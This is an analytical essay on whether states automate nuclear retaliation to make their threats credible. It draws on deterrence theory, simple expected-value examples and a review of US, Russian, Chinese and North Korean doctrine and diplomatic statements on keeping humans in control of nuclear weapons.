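# Do states automate weapons to make their threats credible?

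## What would count as evidence that a state seeks credibility through automation

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It works only if the other side believes the threat, and the other side has reason to doubt it because a leader who fires at another nuclear power invites the destruction of whatever remains of their own country. By 1960 American strategists were discussing a drastic remedy, usually called automated retaliation, in which a machine fires once set conditions are met, whatever the leader would by then prefer. The Soviet Union built something close to it, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", and the film *Dr. Strangelove* made the idea famous.

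Showing that the United States, Russia or China automates weapons to make its threats credible requires evidence of motive as well as of the automation itself. Governments have other reasons to automate, and they hide much of how they command their nuclear forces, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as evidence.

### Why an adversary might not believe a nuclear threat

In a 1959 lecture, the American strategist Daniel Ellsberg described a threat as a game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish the victim. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so a victim who looks one move ahead has reason to expect no punishment for resisting. Automation is one way for the threatener to bind itself irrevocably, which is the first of four solutions Ellsberg listed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). The others are to arrange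 to forfeit something if it doesn't punish, to leave the victim unsure what would be rational, and to appear irrational.

Some threats are harder to believe than others. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody doubts federal troops would defend California, though he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would launch missiles to defend France. He drew the line roughly at the national border. A state needs to do little to convince others that it will defend its homeland, but it has to work to make threats on behalf of anyone else believable.

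Even a threat to retaliate for an attack on the homeland is less credible than it looks. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, pointed out that a president whose anger had cooled would see no way to undo the damage, and that revenge might then make less sense than saving what was left (in Wohlstetter 2010, *Herman Kahn*). For threats that go beyond self-defence, some scholars think the problem is close to insoluble. *Delegating Destruction*, by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), cites statistical work and case studies by Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear blackmail succeeds and attributed its failure to a lack of credibility.

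### Chicken and tied hands

Strategists often picture a nuclear crisis as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each would rather lose than crash, so each has to convince the other that he will not swerve. One way is to throw his steering wheel out of the window, so that he can no longer swerve even if he wants to. Schwartz and Horowitz trace this image to Schelling.

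Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it happen, there is no spare wheel, and the other driver can still turn. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Schelling used the legal phrase "last clear chance" for the opportunity to avoid a collision, and argued that the advantage often goes to whoever leaves that chance to the opponent.

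Political scientists use the term "tying hands" for making a threat believable by removing or penalising one's own option to back down. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) contrasts this with sinking costs, which means spending money up front, for example by mobilising troops, to show that one cares. Slantchev explains that a state bears sunk costs whatever happens, but bears the costs of tied hands only if it fails to carry out the threat. Fearon's example of tied hands was the penalty a leader faces at home for making a public threat and then retreating. That penalty still leaves the leader able to back down, and a leader facing annihilation might well do so.

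A machine could go further and remove the option not to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that public threats, hair-trigger alerts and delegation to officers all leave a decision to some person, whose resolve an adversary can still doubt. They quote another political scientist, Dan Reiter, who says that a computer solves this problem because it is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". They concede that people would still have to design the system, switch it on and, depending on the programming, refrain from overriding it. An adversary could therefore still have some doubt about human will, but it would be about whether leaders would switch the system on rather than whether they would retaliate. Switching it on is the easier choice because leaders make it before any cities have been destroyed.

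In 1960 Herman Kahn described the pure case of automating a weapon for credibility, in pages that a magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device costing perhaps $10 billion and buried thousands of feet down, whose only function is to destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if sensors across the United States detected, say, five nuclear explosions. In a second version, Washington would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union and inform Moscow that the computer would blow up the world at any violation. Kahn meant both versions as caricatures and rejected them. He wrote that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine, and that the first rule of each code would probably forbid the other side's device. His more serious objection was that a failure would kill too many people, too automatically, and nobody could step in.

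### A worked example

Some illustrative numbers make it clearer when automation would help. An attacker gains 10 if nobody punishes the attack, loses 90 if the victim retaliates, and gets 0 by staying at home. If the attacker puts the probability of retaliation at p, then attacking is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p

and this is positive only while p is below 10%.

| Attacker's belief that retaliation will follow | Value of attacking | Choice |
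|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5 | Attack |
| 15% | −5 | Hold back |
| 60% | −50 | Hold back |
| 90% | −80 | Hold back |

Suppose automation raises an attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 5% to 15%, and this is enough to make the attack no longer worthwhile. A rise from 60% to 90% would be much larger but would change nothing, because the attacker was already deterred. A government whose retaliation everyone takes for granted would therefore accept the risks of automation for no benefit. The benefit is greater when attackers strongly doubt a threat, as with threats made on behalf of allies or meant to shield a conquest.

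The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so an attacker who hopes to win 60 instead of 10 holds back only if it puts the chance of retaliation above 40%. The threshold also rises if the machine might fire at a country that has done nothing. If the chance of that is 5%, not attacking is worth −4.5 instead of 0, and the threshold for the original attacker rises to 14.5%, just below the 15% threat. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be inexorable and persuasive, but also controllable and not prone to accidents. One reason is that the risk of an accident makes holding back less attractive.

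A stronger deterrent is not by itself evidence of a commitment device, because deterrence depends on the attacker believing both that the victim *could* strike back and that it *would*. Suppose an attacker is sure the victim's leader would order retaliation but thinks the order has only a 5% chance of getting through. Better radios that raise the chance to 15% would deter this attacker just as well as a machine that replaces a timid leader would deter another, but they leave the leader free to decide whether to retaliate.

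### Arrangements that look like automated retaliation

States use several practices that shorten the process of launching nuclear weapons or protect it from interruption. Writers sometimes confuse these practices, which differ in who makes the final decision.

| Arrangement | What happens | Who takes the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated retaliation | A machine orders or releases a strike in response to attack once set conditions are met | The machine |
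| Predelegation | Lower-ranking people receive authority to use weapons in advance | An officer |
| Launch on warning | A state fires after sensors report incoming missiles and before any warhead has exploded | Normally the national leader |
| Launch under attack | A state fires while an attack is in progress; in Soviet usage, after the first explosions on home territory | Normally the national leader |
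| Communications built to survive attack | Orders can still reach the forces after a strike | Whoever has authority to give the order |

Predelegation is the practice most similar to automation, since it too can make threats credible. Schelling thought that proposals in the 1960s to let American theatre commanders use nuclear weapons were partly meant to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy. He also mentions French commentators who wanted a legal arrangement to put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control. Both are attempts to tie a leader's hands without a machine. An officer may still hold back, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz treat delegation to a computer as the stronger version.

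Launch on warning depends heavily on machines, but a leader still decides, within minutes, whether to launch. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, distinguishes it from a first strike and from a retaliatory strike, and notes that it relies on information from early-warning systems. Robust communications are even further from automating the decision. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, an account of Soviet planning, treats measures to stabilise command links after a surprise attack as a way to make retaliation more feasible. In the terms of the worked example, such measures improve the chance that a state *could* retaliate but don't affect whether it *would*.

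A second set of terms describes how much control people keep over any weapon, nuclear or not. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot act until a person authorises it. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) gives the US Defense Department's 2012 wording, which says such systems "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running.

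Only a system that needs no human approval and that nobody can stop removes human choice from retaliation entirely. If a person must authorise the strike, the adversary can still doubt that the person would do it. If a person can only stop the strike, retaliation goes ahead unless somebody acts, and in the chaos after an attack perhaps nobody will. How much this adds to a threat depends on details such as how long the person has and whether the stop command would still work after the attack, which the phrase "on the loop" does not specify. "In the loop" can be just as vague, since it covers both an officer who reviews the evidence for ten minutes and one who has orders to press a button when a light comes on. The Arms Control Association notes that states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, so a pledge to keep a human in the loop may exclude less than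 it seems to.

### Four signs

If a government were automating to make its threats believable, four things should be visible to someone with full access to the facts.

1. A machine makes or releases the final decision. Talk of automatic response is not enough. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling, who tells the story, adds that Khrushchev may not have had missiles able to reach Washington at the time. He puts President Kennedy's promise of a "full retaliatory response" to any missile fired from Cuba in 1962 in the same class. Both men were describing what they would do, or wanted others to think they would do.

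2. The adversary learns of the arrangement beforehand. Kahn's computer came with a notice to Moscow for this reason. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, recalls the complaint of the film's title character that a doomsday machine has no point if its owners keep it secret. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest how a real government might get the message across: it could test the system in view of others, announce it publicly, or tell the target in private.

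3. The arrangement is hard to cancel. Schelling worried that the Soviets would always expect Washington to think again and find a way to give them "one more chance". A machine with an easy off-switch invites the same expectation. Evidence here would include missing or slow overrides, or orders that forbid their use.

4. Officials give persuading the adversary as their reason. Internal papers and later testimony count for more than speeches, since a speech about deterrence may itself be part of the effort to deter.

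If no machine makes the decision, the case belongs to another category, most often predelegation. Without notice to the adversary or some obstacle to cancelling, the machine could hardly work as a commitment. The reason a state gives for automating is the most direct evidence of motive, but it is also the easiest evidence to fake and the hardest to find.

The signs also apply to conventional weapons. In a footnote, Schelling gives the example of tanks sent to control a riot. Their threat is too drastic to be credible, because demonstrators doubt that the crew would run them over or open fire. A mildly electrified bumper is a more credible threat because it is far less drastic and works automatically.

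### Other reasons to automate, and what secrecy hides

Speed is the most common rival explanation. A defensive gun that must hit an incoming missile within seconds cannot wait for an operator, so its makers would automate it even if no enemy ever knew about it. Another is saving labour, since one person can supervise many machines, or a sensor can monitor an area that would otherwise take a platoon to watch. A government with either motive has no need to tell anyone about the system and no reason to make it hard to switch off, and it will usually want an override.

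Assured retaliation is harder to separate from credibility because it also aims to influence what the adversary believes. Field's article reports a 2019 proposal by two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, for an AI system that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. They wrote that deterrence depends on "an adversary's perception" that it cannot prevent retaliation, which sounds like the language of commitment. But they worried that hypersonic and stealthy missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, and did not suggest that a president might be unwilling to. The proposal is therefore mainly about the ability to retaliate, even though it includes a machine that decides and a concern with persuading the enemy.

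Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, replied that a country with secure second-strike forces, which can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, can tolerate some loss of time because it can always respond later. His reply suggests a way to distinguish between motives for automating. A state that fears decapitation, an attack meant to kill its leaders or cut their links to their forces, has an obvious reason to automate even if no one doubts its resolve. If a state with well-protected forces and leaders automated its retaliation anyway, a wish to make its threats credible by tying its own hands would be a much more likely explanation.

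Secrecy complicates all of this. A state seeking credibility can't keep its machine completely secret, since a machine that the adversary has never heard of cannot change the adversary's mind. But the adversary does not need proof. In the earlier example, the attacker gives a human leader a 5% chance of retaliating. If a machine would retaliate 95% of the time, the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation passes the 10% threshold once the attacker thinks there is about a 6% chance that the machine exists and is on, and a rumour might be enough for that. Schwartz and Horowitz make the same point without the numbers. They say a government could choose ambiguity, as Washington does over Taiwan, and get some of the benefit while avoiding part of the blame and the risk of escalation.

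Public silence is therefore weak evidence that no such machine exists, particularly in a state that publishes little about its nuclear command. It is stronger evidence against an openly declared commitment of the kind Kahn imagined. A private warning to one foreign government, or a hint passed through an intelligence channel, might stay out of the public record for decades. If a state built an automatic system and worked to hide it from the adversary it was aimed at, that would be evidence that the motive was assured retaliation rather than credibility.

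## What official doctrine and law say about human control of nuclear weapons

Seven nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have formally endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. North Korea, by contrast, adopted a law in September 2022 that orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system.

Official texts are the easiest evidence about automation to find, but also the easiest to fake, because governments can make promises that no foreign inspector can check. They are still relevant to motive, because a government that wanted its enemies to believe its weapons would fire automatically would undermine that belief by announcing that a person will always decide.

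### The American pledge

The best-known pledge appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which the Biden administration published in October of that year. The department promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

In the pledge, "informing" covers the warning and advice that a president receives, and "executing" covers the work of the crews who launch the missiles. If a president in a crisis ordered a computer to fire once it detected five nuclear explosions on American soil, the arrangement would break the pledge. A person would have made the decision, but no person would take part in the firing, which is critical to executing it. The arrangement would still break the pledge if an officer could stop the launch but did not have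 to approve it, at least under the department's 2012 definition of "in the loop".

The department also did not define "critical" or explain what the human has to do. An officer who launched on authority that a president had given in advance would also be a human in the loop, so the pledge does not clearly rule out predelegation.

The pledge comes at the end of a paragraph about accidents and unauthorised launches. Just before it, the department wrote that the United States could launch during a nuclear attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". American forces are supposed to survive a first strike and retaliate afterwards, which gives the president time to think. This is the closest the department comes in the review to explaining why the United States needs no automatic system, but it explains only why the country would be able to retaliate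 and assumes that a president would choose to.

The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a summary written for lawmakers six weeks after the pledge, omits it. Congress nevertheless adopted its own version in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, the annual law that sets military policy. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, the section says that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

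The phrase "positive human actions" requires somebody to act before a weapon is used, so a system that fires unless somebody intervenes would not qualify. In other respects Congress promised less than the Pentagon had. The principle covers execution but not the information that reaches the president, and its wording is "should not", which is weaker than "shall not". The section is also about AI, and a computer wired to fire after a set number of explosions might not count as AI, since it could be built from simple sensors and a timer. But a later president can drop a Pentagon policy more easily than a statute, so section 1638 makes the principle somewhat more durable.

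Lawfare's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) called the Pentagon's promise a valuable first step but warned that it might not last, because such commitments depend on time and circumstance. The article argued that the American military felt no need for AI-enabled nuclear weapons partly because it did not see other nuclear powers building them.

After the change of president, the Trump administration repeated the pledge in a May 2026 national report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which five states keep nuclear weapons and the other members forgo them. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration promised to retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The new wording omits the phrase "all actions critical to". Read strictly, it could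 require only one person somewhere in the process of informing the president, where the earlier text required a person at every critical step, though the drafters may only have wanted to shorten the sentence.

### A new strategy that the public may not see

No newer posture review has replaced the 2022 document. The Pentagon decided to carry out a Nuclear Strategy Review instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense, is leading it with the head of US Strategic Command and has said it "is not designed to be a public-facing review", as quoted by Joe Cirincione, a critic of the plan, in nuclear-news' *Pentagon’s secret plan* (2026). The results will shape new presidential guidance on using nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons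 Push* notes that Congress must by law receive a summary of the changes 60 days ahead.

At the NPT conference, the United States pointed to its 2026 National Defense Strategy and National Security Strategy as its latest statements of nuclear security policy. ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap up* (2026) reported that leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had complained in March that the defence strategy took no stance on nuclear weapons. That leaves the US report to the conference as the administration's clearest public commitment to human control. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll of Strategic Command said in August that policy on the conditions for using nuclear weapons would stay the same, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), but those conditions are separate from the question of who or what makes the decision.

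The same officials talk openly about credibility. Colby told a conference in Omaha that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options", meaning limited strikes in proportion to what the United States has at stake in a regional war. The 2022 review similarly listed a low-yield submarine warhead, bombers and cruise missiles among the forces that would stop China from concluding it could gain from a limited nuclear attack. It also suggested non-nuclear options for cases where a nuclear threat "may not be credible".

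A doomsday machine would deal with a president's reluctance to carry out a nuclear threat by taking the choice away. These plans address the same problem with smaller weapons, which are supposed to make the threat one that a president might choose to carry out. It is uncertain whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited, but this approach requires a president who can choose among options, and automation would interfere with that.

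In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American "dead hand" that would have gone further than the Soviet system it was named after. Field reports that they wanted a computer to choose the response from "its own assessment of the inbound threat", without necessarily waiting for a warhead to explode. The computer would have replaced people both in judging the warning and in launching the response, and the Pentagon's 2022 pledge rules out both.

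### Russia

Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. This rules out a launch by a general acting on his own authority, but it is less clear whether it rules out a launch by an automatic system. A president could make the decision in advance and switch on a system that would then launch the weapons by itself, which would comply with the doctrine, if only in form.

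In a comment to the United Nations that the Arms Control Association dates to December 2024, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force. It objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Russia's comment covered military AI in general and included no specific promise about nuclear weapons.

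*Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary published shortly before the 2026 NPT conference, quotes Russia's report to the conference as saying that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment" in nuclear matters at all times. The commentator knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind and found this one encouraging.

Human judgment could count as "decisive" when a leader activates a system in a crisis, even if a computer does everything afterwards. The report also mentions strict control by the country's top political and military leaders, which an unofficial machine translation used by the Arms Control Association renders as "strict oversight". Control means that a person has to release the weapon, whereas oversight may only allow them to stop a machine.

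Russia added that its approach "remains an absolute constant" despite technological progress. If that is true, Moscow thinks its existing arrangements, including anything left of Perimeter, satisfy the pledge, so it could make the pledge without changing them.

Elsewhere in the report, Russia described control over its nuclear weapons as "centralized in all cases and on a permanent basis" and not transferred to anyone. Russia was answering critics who say that it broke the treaty by stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus, so the statement was probably about foreign governments and not Russian officers. Read without that context, it would also rule out predelegation.

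### China

China promises never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The promise restricts when China may launch them but not who or what makes the decision, so an automated system that launched only after nuclear explosions on Chinese soil would comply with it.

A no-first-use policy reduces the need for such a machine. If China keeps to the policy, its only nuclear threat is to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is one of the easier threats to believe. An attacker might still doubt that enough Chinese missiles would survive, but China could address that doubt by protecting its missiles better.

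The Chinese government came closer to the subject in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. In the passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, it called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". A commander who switched on an automatic weapon could still bear responsibility for its use, which can be assigned after the event. The passage does not define "relevant" or name nuclear weapons. Its stated purpose concerns weapons that fire without the leadership's permission, whereas a commitment device would fire with permission given long before. The wording might therefore allow an authorised automatic system, although nothing in it suggests that China wants one.

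### "Informing and executing" compared with "the decision to use"

The remaining four governments have said less. Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI. France, in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, referred to a working paper it submitted with Britain and the United States in August 2022. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan supports the principle of meaningful human control over nuclear use and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

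The broad formula first appeared in the August 2022 paper, in which the three Western governments promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. India's wording is closer to a narrower formula that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping adopted in 2024, which covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The table compares the human role in each text at three stages of a launch.

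| Text | Warning and advice | Decision to use | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-British-French paper, 2022 | Human control and involvement | Left to each state | Human control and involvement |
| US posture review, 2022, and NPT report, 2026 | Human in the loop | President | Human in the loop |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Not covered | President | "Positive human actions" |
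| Russian NPT report, 2026 | Human role "decisive", stage unspecified | President | Human role "decisive", stage unspecified |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Not covered | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" | "Relevant" weapons under human control |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |

Under the narrow formula, a computer could interpret the sensor data, recommend a strike, and send the order to the missiles once a leader approved it. Many specialists worry most about the warning stage. If a computer reports high confidence in its assessment, a leader with only a few minutes to decide may simply accept it, a tendency known as automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that this can reduce the person who is supposed to decide to an observer of the machine's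 decision. Advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, raised a similar concern, and NTI (2025) concludes from their discussions that a human in the loop may be "a necessary but insufficient approach".

The last column matters more for a government that wants to commit itself to retaliating. Automated warning may mislead a leader, but the leader can still refuse to fire, and an adversary can hope for that. With automated execution, a leader could decide during a crisis that an attack will bring retaliation, enter that decision into a machine and lose the chance to reconsider. A lawyer could argue that this respects human control over "the decision to use", but it would be much harder to reconcile with a promise that people will take part in "executing" the decision. The broad formula therefore excludes the only arrangement that would work as a commitment device, while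 the narrow formula arguably allows it.

This shouldn't be given too much weight, because the Biden-Xi wording was probably as much as two rival governments could agree on, and most people would take a statement that humans will control the decision to exclude a doomsday machine.

### North Korea's law on automatic strikes

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament replaced its 2013 law on nuclear forces with a new one. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) quotes the new law's clauses on command. Kim Jong Un holds "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons and appoints the members of a command organisation that assists him "in the whole course from decision concerning nuclear weapons to execution". The law departs from the worldwide pattern by ordering a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under an "operation plan decided in advance", if the command system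 "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces".

An attack can trigger the automatic clause without being nuclear or killing Kim. A separate part of the law, summarised in CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, permits nuclear use when a nuclear or non-nuclear strike on the leadership has happened or "is imminent". The automatic clause was new in 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, it was meant to deter a decapitation strike by showing that killing the leaders would not neutralise the country's nuclear weapons. South Korea has published plans for precision strikes on the North's leadership and missile launchers, and has rehearsed such an attack with the United States.

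Analysts disagree about what "automatically" means. Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, takes it to mean a technical system similar to Perimeter. He thinks reading the clause as delegation or predelegation to officers would go too far. Much depends on North Korea's technology, he says, and he expects it to try to build such a system "in the long term", so his article is more a forecast than evidence that the system existed in 2022.

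38 North's article interprets the clause as standing orders to people. It followed a recent study by the same writers of how Kim could ensure that his forces would fire without him. He could name a successor, give commanders some discretion, or authorise them in advance to act if they lost contact. The model closest to the new law, which the writers call "automatic", gives commanders a recorded or pre-programmed order to launch particular weapons at particular targets. People would carry out the order, but nobody would be expected to review it. Ankit Panda, an American nuclear analyst whom Reuters interviewed for The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, also thought a designated official more likely than a system that fires by default.

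The wording of the law fits standing orders better than a machine. "Placed in danger" calls for judgment, and it is hard to see how a sensor would measure it, whereas Herman Kahn's imaginary machine only had to count nuclear explosions. A machine would also need reliable information about an attack, and Lee himself describes North Korea's early-warning system as weak. The 38 North article suggests that Kim may keep warheads and missiles apart in peacetime to prevent unauthorised use, in which case people would have to put them together before a launch. Leaders have also used "automatically" as a figure of speech in nuclear threats, as Khrushchev did in 1959.

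None of this rules out an automatic system. Jun Bong-geun of South Korea's diplomatic academy notes in APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the law requires North Korean forces to be ready to launch "in any conditions and circumstances". That readiness would suit an automatic system better than separate storage would. Jun expects the command organisation that assists Kim to have only a nominal role, and he thinks the automatic clause makes accidental nuclear use more likely.

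### What the 2026 constitution changed

In September 2023 North Korea's parliament wrote the policy of building up nuclear forces into the constitution, as DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023) reported. In March 2026 it adopted a broader revision, under which Article 89 gives command over the nuclear forces to Kim as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top policy-making body. The chairman "may also delegate authority" over nuclear use to a state command organisation, according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026).

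The automatic-strike clause comes from North Korea's 2022 law, and the new constitution added a provision that lets Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the nuclear command. Several news outlets reported in May that the constitution requires an automatic strike if Kim dies, but the text Fox News quoted as the updated provision closely matches the 2022 law. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* makes the same claim in its headline, but its text describes the delegation provision, which leaves the decision to humans.

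Analysts disagree about how new this is. The Institute for the Study of War says it is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegating nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says that Article 89 very probably just publicises plans that have existed for years, and that the 2022 law already provided for delegated authority. That is hard to reconcile with the site's own 2022 article, which found nothing in the law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to anyone. Kim may always have had both plans and published them separately, or he may have changed his mind as his missiles spread across more launchers and became harder to command from one place.

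Article 89 weakens the case that North Korea has automated nuclear retaliation. If Kim trusted a computer to retaliate, he would have less need to tell the world that his officers might do it. The article also leaves Kim free to choose whether to delegate, since it uses the word "may".

### The texts and the four signs

The table applies the four signs of a commitment device to the official texts.

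| Texts | Does a machine make or release the final decision? | Has the adversary been told? | Is it hard to cancel? | Do officials say the aim is to persuade the adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No; a human must take part | Told the opposite | Does not apply | They discuss credibility, but rely on surviving forces and limited options |
| Russia | No, though an advance decision might fit the wording | Told the opposite | Not addressed | No |
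| China | No, though the wording has gaps | Told the opposite | Not addressed | No; the stated aim is to prevent unauthorised actions |
| Britain, France, India, Pakistan | No | Told the opposite | Does not apply | No |
| North Korea, 2022 law | Unclear; probably people under standing orders | Yes | Partly; the strike is mandatory, but Kim can rewrite the plan | Analysts infer it |
| North Korea, 2026 constitution | No; people with delegated authority | Yes, after a delay | No; delegation is optional | Analysts infer it |

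North Korea's law clearly shows only one sign, publicity. Parliament passed the law unanimously, and the state news agency announced it at once. Pyongyang was slower to publicize Article 89 of its constitution. The constitution had been offline since March 2024, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026), and the South Korean government released the revised text in May 2026. North Korea published it only in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026).

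The evidence on motive comes from outside analysts. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* (2022), from the South Korean government institute IFANS, interprets the clauses on command as part of an effort to add "substance and credibility" to a posture built for fighting a nuclear war. The Institute for the Study of War likewise thinks North Korea may be using Article 89 to make its threat of retaliation believable. But the same clauses could reflect Kim's fear of decapitation and a desire to ensure retaliation, whatever anyone thinks of his resolve.

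In North Korea's case the two motives are hard to separate, because the person whose resolve matters changes when Kim dies. Few people would doubt that Kim would retaliate for an attempt to kill him, but there is more doubt about his generals. According to a 2022 article in 38 North, a successor might prefer not to respond, in order to survive, and an enemy who expected this would be harder to deter. An order that nobody may review addresses that problem by binding the people who outlive Kim, but it works only if the enemy expects the order to get through. The article also warns that if Kim doubted it would get through, he might feel pressure to fire early in a crisis, before he lost the chance.

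Suppose Seoul puts the chance that a launch order survives an attack on Kim at 40%, and the chance that the surviving commanders obey it at 50%. The chance of retaliation is then 20%. It would rise to 40% if commanders were certain to obey their standing orders, or to 50% if communications were certain to survive. The automatic clause of 2022 could help with obedience, if commanders are as disciplined as the law assumes. Delegation under Article 89 could help when communications fail, because an officer closer to the missiles could give the order, but that officer could also decide not to.

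## How states act when asked to agree on human control

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution and three abstained. Yet seven of the nine have endorsed human control in texts of their own, some before the vote and some after.

A government's conduct in diplomacy is a separate test of what it is willing to rule out. It chooses every word of its own doctrine, but in diplomacy it has to accept or refuse wording that other governments want, often in a recorded vote. A refusal can be hard to interpret, because a government may accept the principle and still dislike the wording, the forum or the governments behind the text.

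### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

Both points come at the end of a paragraph about AI, but the sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. Taken literally, it covers simple machines as well as AI.

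China published its own account. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared the two accounts and found an equivalent line in the last sentence of the Chinese version's main body. The line came after a warning that trust would suffer if America "always says one thing but does another", and after four "red lines" on subjects such as Taiwan. The institute thought the placing might reflect Chinese reluctance, since earlier reports had described Washington as pushing Beijing towards such an agreement. The placing is weak evidence of reluctance, because Xi seems to have used the document mainly to address the incoming Trump administration, and arms control would not have come first in any case.

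The American effort was already public in May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States would welcome a pledge from China and Russia to match the Western ones, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported. At their previous summit, in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi had agreed to work on AI risk but had not reached an agreement about nuclear weapons.

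Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made this statement before. When a reporter asked how imminent the danger was, Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House transcript. He worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". American officials therefore valued the statement mostly as a start to talks, and did not claim that it had stopped a Chinese plan to automate.

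Neither government defined the statement's term "human control" or said when a "decision to use" begins and ends, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance. Sullivan called the statement a basic principle to build on, but added that he was "not projecting that there will be further steps". When asked, he said he had no assurance that Donald Trump would carry it forward.

Washington and Beijing each told the other that a person would decide whether to fire its missiles. This counts slightly against the idea that either country wants a commitment device. If either wanted an enemy to believe that its missiles would fire by themselves, the other was the enemy it most needed to convince.

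### Texts written for many governments

A summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, two months before Lima, closed with a document called the Blueprint for Action. Like the Lima agreement, it dealt with human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it. A reporter reminded Sullivan of this and asked whether China's position had changed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he said, and did not elaborate.

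China may have agreed in Lima after refusing in Seoul because the Lima wording required it to accept only that humans would control the decision itself. The setting may also have mattered, since a joint statement by two presidents put China on an equal footing with America, whereas an American ally had organised the Seoul text and China would have been one signatory among dozens. If China had refused in Seoul because it wanted to keep automated retaliation available, it would have been odd to disown that option in front of its main rival so soon afterwards. The Lima wording does leave a loophole, because humans could make the decision in advance and leave a machine to carry it out. But the quick change still suggests that refusing a text written for many governments is poor evidence that a state wants to automate.

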